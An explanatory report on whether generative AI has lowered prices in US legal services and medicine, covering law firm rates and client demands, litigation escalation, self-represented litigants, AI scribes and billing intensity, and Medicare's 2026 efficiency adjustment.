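Prices at the top of the American legal market have risen quickly since law firms began using generative AI. In 2025 the 100 US firms with the highest revenue (the Am Law 100) reported 13% revenue growth. Thomson Reuters, which collects billing data from 50 of these firms, found that lawyers' hours rose by 0.1%, while worked rates, the hourly rates clients agree to pay after discounts, rose by about 9%. Hours and rates therefore explain about nine of the 13 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues, who compare the two sets of figures, point out that the revenue figure also covers fixed fees, foreign offices and the 50 firms missing from the billing data.

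Standard rates averaged more than $1,000 an hour at Am Law 100 firms and about $600 elsewhere. Companies with tight budgets moved routine and some moderately complex work to the cheaper firms. Midsize firms, those outside the top 200, billed nearly 5% more hours in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier.

| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Billable hours, average firm | up 1.9% | up 2.7% (first quarter) |
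| Worked rates, average firm | up 7.3% | up 7.0% (first quarter) |
| Revenue, largest firms | up 13.0% | up 12.4% (first half) |

The first-quarter figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), and the revenue figure for 2026 comes from Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026*. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) found that hours were on course for their strongest year since 2021 and that rates again rose steeply. Thomson Reuters had expected the boom to end, with hours shrinking by the middle of 2026. The pattern between firms reversed, with hours per lawyer growing at the largest firms and falling at midsize ones.

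### Why this does not show that AI raised prices

Law firms' rates were rising before generative AI arrived. For years they rose about one percentage point faster than inflation. Inflation briefly outpaced them in 2022, and firms responded with larger increases that continued after inflation fell back to about 3%. Thomson Reuters dates the upward trend to 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

Firms also had other reasons to charge more in 2025. New tariffs and sudden changes in regulation led companies to seek legal advice, and lawsuits and deals, which usually rise and fall at different times, grew together. The largest firms were concentrating on work for private equity funds, which buy and sell whole companies and pay very high fees. Firms spent 8.2% more on lawyers' pay, partly because they hired more lawyers. Few firms used AI to justify higher rates, and firm leaders were more worried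 about having to justify the current ones.

If AI were reshaping the legal market, the change might be largest where AI works best. Zhang and colleagues compared AI models' scores on a legal benchmark with large firms' billable hours in different practice areas. The models did well in patent and tax work, where hours have fallen since 2019. Most of that fall came before 2022, and after that hours did not fall systematically faster in practice areas where the models scored higher.

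These figures do not show that AI failed to lower prices either, because an hourly rate is not the price of a job. A job that took ten hours at $1,000 an hour cost $10,000. If AI cuts it to nine hours and the rate rises by 9%, the job costs $9,810, and the firm's total hours stay the same if it takes on 11% more jobs. Because Thomson Reuters counts hours rather than jobs, its data would look the same whether the price of each job had fallen slightly or risen by the full 9%.

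Thomson Reuters found that clients spent less per hour on the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, even though the average firm raised its rates, because so much work moved to cheaper firms. Suppose a company buys 60 hours from a firm that charges $1,000 an hour and 40 hours from one that charges $600, for an average of $840. The next year the firms charge $1,090 and $642, but the company moves 20 hours from the expensive firm to the cheaper one. Its average rate falls 2%, to $821.

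### What clients are asking for

In-house lawyers have become more demanding since October 2025, when nearly 60% of those surveyed by the Association of Corporate Counsel said they had noticed no savings from their law firms' use of AI. Thomson Reuters reported that, in research from the same year, more than 80% of senior in-house lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI.

Around the start of September 2026, the Financial Times reported that large Wall Street banks wanted lower legal bills. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, told the newspaper that the bank expected to pay significantly less for legal work on a deal if AI reduced the hours. eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks* (2026) reports that Citi now asks law firms bidding for its work to state how much they are saving with AI. Meshel expected a new arrangement based on these bids within a year.

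Morgan Stanley is going further and plans, by the end of 2026, to put most of its outside legal work out to competitive tender and pay for it through alternatives to hourly billing, such as fixed fees, according to HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*. Its general counsel, Eric Grossman, called top lawyers' current pay model "extraordinarily unstable". Goldman Sachs is also pressing firms to show how their AI savings affect its bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026).

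When a bank asks law firms what they save, every firm has a reason to report a small saving, because admitting that it has halved its hours invites the bank to halve the bill. Competitive bidding does not depend on honest answers, because a firm that asks for too much can lose the work to a rival. Morgan Stanley's tender should therefore put more pressure on prices than Citi's question, as long as several firms that the bank trusts want the work. The banks have only announced what they want so far, and it is too early to know what they will get.

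Other large clients are raising the subject too. The financial news service 9fin reports that requests for AI-related discounts are still at an early stage and hard to quantify, but one corporate restructuring partner said the question came up "in almost every pitch I see". In November 2026 leading general counsel warned that firms would lose work unless they could show that they were passing on savings, according to Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026).

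Companies can also threaten to do the work themselves. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI*, describes companies that increasingly do so with in-house lawyers and AI. Zhang and colleagues model this choice. A company that handles a type of job in-house pays a fixed cost for staff and supervision, plus a cost for each job. It should do so if it has enough jobs to spread the fixed cost over:

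minimum number of jobs a year = fixed cost / (outside price − in-house cost per job)

Suppose handling legal work in-house has a fixed cost of $300,000 a year plus $1,000 per job, while an outside firm charges $3,000 per job. The company needs at least 150 jobs a year to break even by doing the work itself. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $200,000 and the in-house cost per job to $500, it needs only 80. But if the outside firm responds by lowering its price to $1,500, the minimum rises to 200. A company can therefore get a lower price by threatening to bring work in-house, even if it never does so.

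There is little sign in employment data that companies were moving legal work in-house on a large scale by 2024. That year, 29.0% of lawyers employed in the private sector worked outside the legal industry, mostly as in-house counsel, compared with 28.7% in 2019. Most of the growth in that share came in the 2010s. These data end in 2024, however, and AI has improved since then. On a benchmark made by the legal AI company Harvey, the share of tasks the best model completed without any error rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October.

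Software companies' surveys seem to disagree about whether AI is taking work from lawyers. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) covers an October report in which Clio found that AI was raising lawyers' billable hours, and one in which Everlaw found that in-house teams were using it to spend less on outside firms. Both could be right, since lawyers who spend less time on administration can bill more hours even as large companies send out less of their routine work.

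### How cheaper rivals can raise a leading firm's price

Zhang and colleagues show that strong competition for part of a leading firm's work could raise its rates, just as a lack of competition could. In their model, clients have legal matters of different value and choose either a premium law firm or a cheaper rival for each one. Clients allow AI on a matter when its benefits outweigh the risk of mistakes or leaks. That risk grows with the amount at stake, so they tend to forbid AI on their most valuable matters.

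The model's main result needs several assumptions:

- Clients are less sensitive to price on matters where they forbid AI than on matters where they allow it.
- The premium firm charges the same price for both kinds of work.
- The rival gets better at AI-assisted work but does not change its fee.
- The premium firm's own use of AI stays the same.

Suppose, for example, that the premium firm charges $900 for an hour of work that costs it $400 to supply. Each week it sells 300 hours on matters where clients forbid AI and 600 hours where they allow it. If it raised its price by $10, it would lose 1% of the hours in the first group, or three hours, and 2.5% in the second, or 15 hours. The firm would collect $10 more on 900 hours, which is $9,000, but lose 18 hours that each brought in $500 more than they cost, which is also $9,000, so it has nothing to gain from changing its price.

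When the rival improves, the premium firm loses about 320 of the 600 hours on which clients allow AI. The same $10 rise would now bring in about $5,800 on the remaining 580 hours and drive away only about ten hours, worth $5,000. The firm therefore keeps raising its price until it reaches $1,000, an increase of 11%, and sells about 490 hours a week.

Something similar can happen with medicines. When cheap generic copies of a drug arrive, price-sensitive patients switch to them, and the original maker may profit most by charging its loyal patients more.

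In the example, the premium firm's weekly revenue falls from $810,000 to about $490,000, and its profit falls too. In the model generally, a better rival cannot increase the premium firm's profit if nothing else changes. Yet the revenue and profits of the Am Law 100 grew strongly in 2025. If the model describes what happened, the whole market must have grown enough to make up for the work these firms lost. The surge in demand that Thomson Reuters describes makes this possible, but it could also have pushed up rates without cheaper rivals.

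Relaxing the assumptions weakens the result. If the premium firm also uses AI, its costs fall and it wins back some work, and both changes can lower its price. If the rival raised its fee as it improved, less work would leave the premium firm. Zhang and colleagues leave others to test whether the clients who pay most are the most likely to forbid AI.

Average rates can also rise when no client pays more. Suppose the firm charges $1,100 an hour for work on which clients forbid AI and $800 for the rest. If it bills 300 hours at the higher rate and 600 at the lower, its average rate is $900. If it then loses 320 of the cheaper hours, the average rises 6%, to about $955, although neither price has changed. The largest firms' move towards private equity work would have the same effect.

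Clients who stay with the leading firms pay what they paid before if the mix of work has changed, but pay more if the firms raised prices because their price-sensitive clients left. Zhang and colleagues accept that average rates cannot distinguish the two explanations. A large company could distinguish them by comparing what the same firm charged it for the same kind of job in different years.

### When opponents both work faster

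Clients may gain little even when lawyers pass on all the savings. Curl and colleagues expect both sides of a lawsuit to use AI to do more work, like the client in the earlier example who needed 40 motions instead of ten.

In the simplest economic model of a contest, clients gain nothing when the price of legal work falls. Suppose two companies fight over $400,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. Each side adds work until another dollar spent would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar. Each therefore spends a quarter of the amount in dispute, or $100,000, whatever the work costs. At $500 an hour, that buys 200 hours. If AI halves the price of the same work, each side buys twice as much. Both still spend $100,000 and have a 50% chance of winning, even though the lawyers' pass-through is 100%.

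If only one company uses AI, its chance of winning rises to two thirds, and each spends about $89,000. Neither can safely ignore AI, but once both adopt it, they are back where they started.

Real lawsuits have limits that the model leaves out. Courts cap the length of many filings, extra work eventually stops helping, and some clients run out of money. Lawyers can also try to make the case expensive for the other side. Curl and colleagues cite a basic premise of litigation economics, that a side with higher costs usually settles on worse terms.

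#### Digital discovery

The closest precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A party can ask for far more than it needs, which forces its opponent to search and check it all. The opponent can respond by handing over large amounts of irrelevant material. Such tactics predate computers, and in one paper-era case a party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard to read.

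Digital search could have made discovery much cheaper, but companies also began to keep far more documents, which gave lawyers more to ask for. Discovery accounts for a third to a half of the cost of lawsuits that use it. A survey of Fortune 200 companies found that the average company's costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than 1,000 pages in discovery for every page they used at trial.

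This evidence is suggestive at best, and Curl and colleagues say it cannot establish what digitization caused. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2000 and 2008, so if the survey did not adjust for inflation, the real increase was about 40%. The companies may have faced more or bigger lawsuits. Large companies and their lawyers also have an interest in showing that discovery is a burden, since they often have to hand over the documents. Most importantly, nobody knows what discovery would have cost if the number of digital documents had grown but search tools had not improved, and it might have been much more.

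The figures also end before American courts began to approve technology-assisted review, in which lawyers label a sample of documents and software sorts the rest. Legal scholars David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach hope the technology can eventually make discovery more efficient, but accept that this is far from certain. Federal rules require discovery requests to be proportional to the needs of the case, so if each document costs less to review, a judge may allow a lawyer to request more documents.

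AI may weaken one old tactic, overwhelming an opponent with documents, which works only while reading them is slow and expensive. Modern models read quickly, so discovery could become cheaper even if both sides keep requesting too many documents.

#### Longer contracts

Contracts have also grown longer. The average merger agreement went from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, and its language became considerably harder to read. Lawyers on each side try to close gaps that the other side could exploit later, and they can always add more clauses to do so.

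John Coates, a law professor, argues that the extra length is a useful response to new legal risks. If so, clients got more for their money. Other scholars point out that German contracts seem to work about as well with fewer words, so some of the length may reflect the threat of American lawsuits. The page counts do not settle this or show that word processors caused the growth. Curl and colleagues expect less escalation in deals than in lawsuits, because a well-drafted agreement can benefit both sides.

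#### Signs of escalation since AI

Large firms' litigation hours were about 9% higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to figures Zhang and colleagues compiled. Escalation would explain the increase, but so would more lawsuits, and the political upheaval of 2025 led to many disputes. Data on hours per case would be better evidence of escalation.

A smaller sign comes from clients, some of whom now send their lawyers long documents written by AI. LawFuel's *The AI-Armed Client Sees Lawyers Rewriting Their Fee Agreements* (2026) reports that lawyers have added clauses to their fee agreements that charge for dealing with these documents. The text costs the client nothing to produce, but a lawyer still has to read it and will bill for the time.

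### People who sue without a lawyer

AI's effect on who goes to court is easier to measure. Anyone can sue in an American court without a lawyer, and can now ask a chatbot for help. Between 2005 and 2022, an average of 10.7% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved someone representing themselves. The share never rose above 12.1% in those years, but it has risen quickly since.

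| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party | Estimated rise since 2022, relative to prisoners' cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.6% | |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 0.3 points |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 6.6 points |

The last column is the main estimate by Zhang and colleagues. They compared non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal court districts. About nine in ten prisoners already represented themselves, and presumably few of them can use a chatbot. Anything that affected both groups in the same district and year, such as a backlog or a new filing fee, drops out of the comparison. The share of non-prisoners representing themselves had already been rising slowly relative to the prisoners' share before 2022. When they allowed for that trend, the estimate for 2025 fell to 5.7 points.

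The pattern fits the idea that AI made drafting easier. The increase was largest in cases where the person suing has to write a substantial complaint. The share of people suing without a lawyer in civil rights cases rose from an average of 26% before 2023 to 38% in 2025, while the share in intellectual property cases barely changed. California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form and generally keep lawyers out of hearings, received no more cases than before. The rise also followed the growth of ChatGPT, which had about 40 million weekly users in fiscal 2023 and 490 million in fiscal 2025.

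This evidence does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the court records do not show who used it. Part of the estimate also comes from a fall in the comparison group. The share of prisoners representing themselves had stayed between 91% and 94% in nearly every year, but fell to 89.5% in 2025. The non-prisoner share on its own rose by 5.2 points.

Changes in federal policy may also have prompted some of the filings. People filed 36% more civil rights cases in 2025 than in an average year between 2010 and 2022. In immigration cases, the share of people suing without a lawyer rose by 17 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, which the researchers attribute to detainees challenging their detention during a surge in enforcement.

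Much less is known about how these cases ended. Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints at higher rates, but they give no figures or source. A higher rate would not prove that AI writes bad complaints, because AI may also encourage people with weak cases to file.

#### The burden on courts

In the 89 districts, self-represented cases rose 86% between 2022 and 2025, from 22,234 to 41,377. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer rose 21%, from 169,308 to 205,232, and accounted for about two thirds of the 29% overall increase. However, 2022 was a low point. Compared with 2019, 2025 had 3% fewer cases with lawyers and 62% more self-represented cases.

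Yonathan Arbel, a law professor whom Curl and colleagues cite, expects AI to increase the volume of litigation two to five times. Federal courts are still far from such an increase. If it happened, judges could make it harder to sue or restrict the use of AI, but both would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. They could also take longer to decide each case or leave more to assistants. Some state courts did this when debt-collection lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and a few now run "judgeless courtrooms" with loose rules of evidence.

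Hiring more judges would be the most direct solution, but Arbel calculates that moving all public funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. AI could help judges too, and an early report from Brazil suggests it is speeding up courts there. Curl and colleagues would still have human judges make the decisions, which limits how much faster courts can become.

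#### Is this a price fall that fee data miss?

Surveys of lawyers' fees leave out people who stop paying a lawyer or never would have paid one, just as surveys of tax preparers' fees leave out people who switch to software. Zhang and colleagues model the choice such a person faces, and an example with made-up numbers shows what the fee data could miss.

Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 and wins 60% of the time. A person without a lawyer wins 30% of the time and would pay $6,000 to avoid the work of drafting. AI reduces that amount to $1,500.

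| Value of the claim | Best choice before AI | Best choice with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Give up | File alone, expected gain $1,500 |
| $20,000 | Hire a lawyer, expected gain $2,000 | File alone, expected gain $4,500 |
| $50,000 | Hire a lawyer, expected gain $20,000 | Hire a lawyer, expected gain $20,000 |

Fee data don't measure what either person gains. The person with the $20,000 claim saves a $10,000 fee but gains only $2,500 overall, because they are now half as likely to win and have to do some of the work themselves. Counting the whole fee as a price cut would overstate the benefit. The person with the $10,000 claim paid no fee before, but can now pursue a claim that used to cost more than it was worth.

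These gains depend on the chance of winning. If a person acting alone wins only 10% of the time, the $10,000 claim is worth $1,000 on average but takes $1,500 worth of effort to pursue, so filing it is a mistake. An inexperienced litigant with a polished complaint may not realise the odds are poor, which makes the missing evidence on dismissals important.

Most of the new litigants probably did not replace a lawyer. Households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services was already 9% above its pre-2020 trend in 2022, and it was 12% above the trend in 2025. Households overall have not stopped paying lawyers, although some people may have.

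The federal numbers are also too small to change total household legal spending much. The 6.6-point increase amounts to about 16,000 cases a year. If each of those people had saved $10,000, the total would be $160 million, less than 0.2% of the more than $100 billion that American households spend on legal services each year. Self-representation could matter much more in state courts, which hear most divorces, evictions and debt cases, but Zhang and colleagues studied federal courts.

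Defendants also have to answer each of these lawsuits, and companies and public bodies usually pay a lawyer to do it. A complaint that takes $1,500 of effort to write might, for example, cost the defendant $10,000 to answer. Making it cheaper for one side to sue can therefore raise the other side's spending on lawyers.

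## Medicine: fees set by insurers and governments

A company that suspects its law firm of keeping the savings from AI can ask other firms to bid for the work, but a patient whose price comes from a fee schedule can rarely do the same. The most influential fee schedule in the United States is Medicare's. The bill can change before the scheduled prices do if AI leads doctors to bill for different services.

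### How Medicare builds a fee

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives each service points called relative value units (RVUs) for the doctor's time and effort (the work RVUs), practice expenses and liability insurance. CMS adjusts the points for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The 2026 factor is $33.40 for most doctors and $33.57 for those in approved programmes that hold them accountable for quality and cost (Franco and Crossan, 2025, *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*).

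Suppose an office visit is worth 3.8 points and local costs are average.

| Part of the fee | Points (RVUs) | 2026 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's work | 2.00 | $66.80 |
| Practice expenses | 1.60 | $53.44 |
| Liability insurance | 0.20 | $6.68 |
| Total | 3.80 | $126.92 |

If a $126.92 visit and its paperwork take 30 minutes, the doctor brings in about $254 an hour. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, cites a study in which AI scribes saved clinicians two minutes per appointment. At 28 minutes a visit, a doctor who fills the freed time with patients brings in about $272 an hour, 7% more, but each visit still costs $126.92.

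Doctors bill office visits at one of several levels, based on either the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time spent. A doctor who bills by time could lose money by finishing notes faster, since less total time may put the visit at a lower level. Billing by complexity avoids that problem, and a fuller note can support a higher level.

### How long a revision takes

The American Medical Association (AMA) runs the committee of doctors that debated the cataract fee, and the committee advises CMS on the points for every kind of service. The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026) gives the history of several reviews. In April 2025 the committee flagged CT scans of the arm because Medicare was paying for a lot of them. Specialists completed a survey in time for a meeting in January 2026, and CMS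 proposed to use the results starting in January 2027, about 21 months after the committee flagged the scans. The process might have taken longer for a service that had become quicker to perform but was not billed as often.

In 2022, the committee noticed that doctors were increasingly billing for a scan of the blood vessels in the head together with one of those in the neck. Read separately, the two scans are worth 1.17 work points each, or 2.34 in total. CMS proposed a combined code worth 1.77 points, which is 24% less, to take effect in 2027, about five years after the committee noticed the pattern.

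Doctors on the committee sometimes recommend keeping a procedure's work points unchanged even when it takes less time. They found that one treatment of varicose veins had become shorter but advised CMS to keep it at 2.93 points. CMS proposed 2.62 because it saw no evidence that the work had become more intense. Such disputes are uncommon, and CMS proposed to accept 88% of the committee's recommendations for 2027, according to the American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

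CMS now openly criticizes the surveys behind these values, calling them unreliable and citing low response rates in its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). It also has several years of data suggesting that many surgeons do not provide the follow-up visits included in their fees, though the AMA considers those data flawed. Even when CMS decides that a fee is too high, the law generally limits the cut to 19% a year unless the billing code is new or revised.

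Medicare as a whole does not save money when CMS lowers the points for a service. Kent explains in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, a consultant's guide, that changes to the points are not allowed to change total spending by more than $20 million. If CMS cuts the points for scans, it must raise the conversion factor, so the money goes to other doctors. Patients then pay less for scans and slightly more for other services.

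The requirement applies only to CMS's changes to the price list, so spending can still rise when doctors bill for more visits or higher-level visits. Doctors as a group therefore keep the money when CMS finds that a service has become quicker, and they earn extra when AI helps them bill more.

### Do AI notes raise the bill?

AI scribes are the best available test of this because many doctors already use them and insurers have records of what those doctors billed. In an AMA survey cited by GAO, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. The measure that matters for spending is coding intensity, the average complexity and cost of the services billed for a given set of patients.

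#### One health system, with a comparison group

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco studied nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors in one health system between January 2023 and April 2025. During that time, 698 of the doctors started using an AI scribe and the other 867 did not.

| Difference associated with using a scribe | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Visits per week | 0.80 more (2.8%) |
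| RVUs per week | 1.81 more (5.8%) |
| Revenue per doctor per year, at 2025 Medicare rates | $3,044 more |
| Share of claims that insurers denied | No difference |

RVUs rose about twice as fast as visits, so the doctors billed roughly 3% more RVUs per visit. About half of the extra revenue therefore came from more visits and half from billing more for each one. On the $126.92 visit, 3% is almost $4. Doctors may have provided more care during each visit, or written notes that justified a higher billing level for the same care. A. Jay Holmgren, who led the study, says this question is still open.

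At about 29 patients a week, saving two minutes on each would have given these doctors about an extra hour a week. Extra visits probably took up less than half of that time, as in the multisite study of scribes described earlier.

This is the strongest of the billing studies because it compares users with non-users in the same organisation. But the doctors chose whether to use the scribe, and those who volunteered early may already have been planning to see more patients. Two private donors paid for part of the work. The data end in April 2025, and the software has improved since.

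#### Six health systems, without one

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers 2018 to 2024. Trilliant, which sells health data and advice to hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, picked six large health systems that had publicly announced they were using AI scribes and measured the share of their office visits billed at the two highest levels. For established patients, that share rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the system. For new patients, it rose by 12 to 20 points, and in one system it reached 80%.

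These increases are too large and too early to attribute to AI scribes alone. Hospitals began to adopt the software quickly only towards the end of the period. New billing rules in 2021 also made higher visit levels easier to justify by giving less weight to the patient's history and physical examination. Trilliant describes no comparison group of systems without scribes. Its earlier figures suggest that such a group would also have shown a rise, since the share of visits to doctors' offices billed at the second-highest level rose nationally from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

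Trilliant concludes that the shift probably reflects better notes and is unlikely to be fraud, because fraud would require software companies or doctors in unrelated health systems to conspire. But if a scribe suggests the higher billing level whenever a case is borderline, and busy doctors accept the suggestion, bills will rise everywhere that uses it, even without better notes or a conspiracy.

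Trilliant estimates that the gap between neighbouring visit levels is perhaps $10 to $40. If one visit in ten moved up a level, the average visit would cost $1 to $4 more.

#### The insurers' estimate of $2.3 billion

The largest estimate comes from the insurers' side. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), an article from the professional body for hospital finance staff, describes an analysis by Blue Health Intelligence, a data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. Its researchers examined hospital claims that these insurers paid between spring 2022 and early 2025, and estimated that AI-assisted coding had added $663 million to inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending. The estimate covers hospital billing software in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of AI scribes.

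The researchers singled out the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest. The share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13.1 percentage points in these hospitals, to 59.8%, and by 4.2 points in the rest. The researchers took such a large, rapid change as a sign that something unusual was happening. But fast growth alone is not evidence that a hospital used AI, since the hospital might have hired better coders or taken over a unit with sicker patients.

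The researchers' most specific evidence came from maternity cases. In the fast-growing hospitals, the share of maternity admissions coded with anaemia from blood loss rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while in other hospitals it rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. Blood transfusions, a common treatment for severe cases, hardly increased, so the researchers suspected that the patients were no sicker than before.

#### The hospitals' reply

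Hospitals say the old bills were too low. Shawn Stack of HFMA argues that the estimate confuses accurate records with aggressive coding, because the software often finds conditions that were in the patient's record but nobody had coded. He also points out that doctors treat many cases of anaemia after birth with iron or monitoring, so a flat transfusion rate does not mean the diagnoses are false. Trilliant adds that doctors may have billed too little in the past for fear of breaking the law on false claims.

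The maternity figures partly support him. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, which suggests that they had been missing cases. However, their rate kept rising after they caught up, and ended 50% higher than everyone else's. Either the other hospitals still miss many cases or the fast-growing ones now code too many.

Coding disputes were expensive before AI. Trilliant cites an estimate that hospitals received $14.6 billion more in 2019 than they would have under earlier inpatient coding practices. Insurers also have a financial stake in coding, because Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members. Kaiser Permanente, which runs both hospitals and health plans, agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations of fraudulent coding.

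The bill for the same care is higher whether the hospitals or the insurers are right. If the hospitals are right, insurers used to underpay and now pay the proper amount, which may be fair. If the insurers are right, the higher bill is wrong. In either case, the time that AI saves does not lower what anyone pays.

Insurers have begun to respond by "down-coding" claims, or paying them as if the doctor had billed for a lower-level visit. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, calls the result the "AI coding wars" and suspects that the truth about the extra coding lies somewhere between the two sides' accounts. UCSF's finding that denials did not increase does not rule out down-coding, because an insurer that pays for a cheaper visit has not denied the claim.

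#### Better evidence

UCSF is using the same donors' gift to set up a platform to monitor how AI tools affect patient care, and its researchers have called for studies that separate real extra work from changes in coding. A convincing study would assign scribes to doctors at random and have independent coders, who don't know which doctors had scribes, determine the correct billing level for each visit from a recording. Trilliant argues that insurers could already audit claims this way, since scribes record everything said in the room. GAO notes, however, that some products do not keep the recordings or transcripts, and that few independent studies have tested their accuracy.

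### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

Reviewing thousands of services one at a time is slow, so in 2026 CMS also tried to recover savings from many of them at once. The 2.5% cut in the points for cataract surgeons' work was part of this "efficiency adjustment", which has applied to about 7,700 services since 1 January. CMS reasons that doctors get faster at a procedure with repetition and as technology and working methods improve. Cheney reports in the trade publication HealthLeaders that CMS also cited research suggesting that the times used to set many fees were "overinflated".

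CMS arrived at 2.5% by adding up five yearly productivity growth figures from the Medicare Economic Index, its measure of the cost of running a practice. The agency did not measure how much faster any particular service had become. Newer data would have given 3.6%, but it chose the lower number to move gradually. It plans to repeat the calculation every three years, next in 2029.

The adjustment applies mainly to surgery, other procedures, scans and diagnostic tests. CMS exempted services that it prices by time, including office visits, psychotherapy, care management and physical therapy. It also exempted maternity packages, services on Medicare's telehealth list and services that were new in 2026.

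The adjustment exempts office visits, where AI scribes save time, so it misses the best-documented saving from AI in medicine. It may even shift money in the wrong direction, toward those visits. Changes in points cannot alter total spending, so the cut helped to pay for a 0.49% increase in the 2026 conversion factor, which raised the fee for office visits. That increase shrank from 0.55% when CMS exempted more services than it had first planned.

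The next table compares the office visit from the earlier example with a procedure that earned the same points in 2025. It assumes that only the work points and the conversion factor change.

| Year | Conversion factor | Office visit (3.80 points) | Procedure (3.75 points from 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $32.35 | $122.92 | $122.92 |
| 2026 | $33.40 | $126.92 | $125.25 |
| 2027 | $32.63 | $123.99 | $122.36 |

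The 2.5% cut lowers the procedure's fee by only 1.3%, since work makes up about half of the points. Many doctors lost or gained more from another part of the 2026 rule, which reduced practice-expense points for services in hospitals. The AMA estimates that this change cut payments by 7% for services in hospitals and similar facilities and raised them by 4% for those in doctors' offices.

#### Doctors' objections

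Medical organisations strongly opposed the adjustment. According to the AMA, it affects more than 7,000 services, or 95% of those that doctors provide (*Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*, Becker's Hospital Review). That percentage presumably counts each service on the price list once, since office visits, which are far more common than any operation, are exempt.

One fair objection is that the productivity figure covers the whole private economy outside farming and doesn't measure how long a hip replacement takes. Every procedure on the list loses the same 2.5%, whether AI has halved the work or surgeons need as long as they did 20 years ago, as the earlier evidence on hernia repair suggests some do. The cut is also far too small to reflect a large time saving. If AI halved the time for a service and CMS cut its points by 2.5% every three years, the points would take about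 82 years to halve.

This approach does avoid the weakness of the surveys, because CMS can calculate the figure without asking doctors how long they take. A rough correction every three years may also recover more than precise reviews that seldom happen. The correction would work better if CMS also used measured times, such as those from operating-room records, for the services where technology has changed most.

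Doctors also object that Medicare does not raise their fees with inflation. The Medicare Economic Index measures growth in practice costs minus productivity growth. CMS expects the index to rise 2.5% in 2027, but under current law most doctors' fees rise only 0.25% a year. As doctors see it, CMS applies the index's productivity deduction to their fees without giving them the increase it is normally subtracted from.

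Doctors lose more from fees lagging behind their costs than from the efficiency adjustment. If practice costs rise by 2.5% a year and the conversion factor by 0.25%, a fee loses about 6.4% of its real value in three years. The efficiency adjustment cuts the fee for the procedure in the example by about another 1.3%. Few doctors have opted out of Medicare so far, but its trustees warn that if fees keep falling behind costs, patients will have serious trouble finding a doctor who accepts it in the long term.

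### The final rule for 2027

CMS's final rule for 2027, published on 4 November 2026, cuts the conversion factor for most doctors by 2.31%, to $32.63. CMS had proposed a cut of 1.68% in July. According to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), most of the cut comes from the end of a 2.5% raise that Congress granted for 2026 only, which has nothing to do with efficiency. Congress could still replace the money.

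The efficiency adjustment is not scheduled to cut points again in 2027, but the first cut remains in effect. CMS's only change related to the adjustment in its proposal for that year was a correction. The committee had based its recommendations for a few services on points from before the cut, and CMS adjusted them to match.

The rule does recover a different kind of saving. According to CMS, when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for whichever is cheaper, because the two overlap. If the cheaper service is the $123.99 visit, Medicare saves about $25. CMS had proposed a 50% cut. The AMA promised to fight it, arguing that the points for these procedures already leave out any work that belongs to the visit. The smaller cut left less money to redistribute, which may be one reason the conversion factor ended up lower than CMS had proposed.

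### Paying for AI software and reading scans

Doctors buy some AI software to save time, but other software produces a medical result itself, for instance by estimating from a CT scan how well blood flows through an artery. Medicare has to decide whether such a result is a service with its own price.

In July 2026 CMS proposed a general approach to such products, which it wants to call "software as a medical service". Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the new payment framework proposed for hospital outpatient departments. In its proposal for doctors' fees, CMS wanted to move ten billing codes for software that analyses laboratory results to the doctors' price list and let its regional contractors set the prices, as it commonly does when it lacks the data to set a national price. CMS changed other parts of the July package before November, so these proposals are a better guide to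 the direction of policy than to its final terms.

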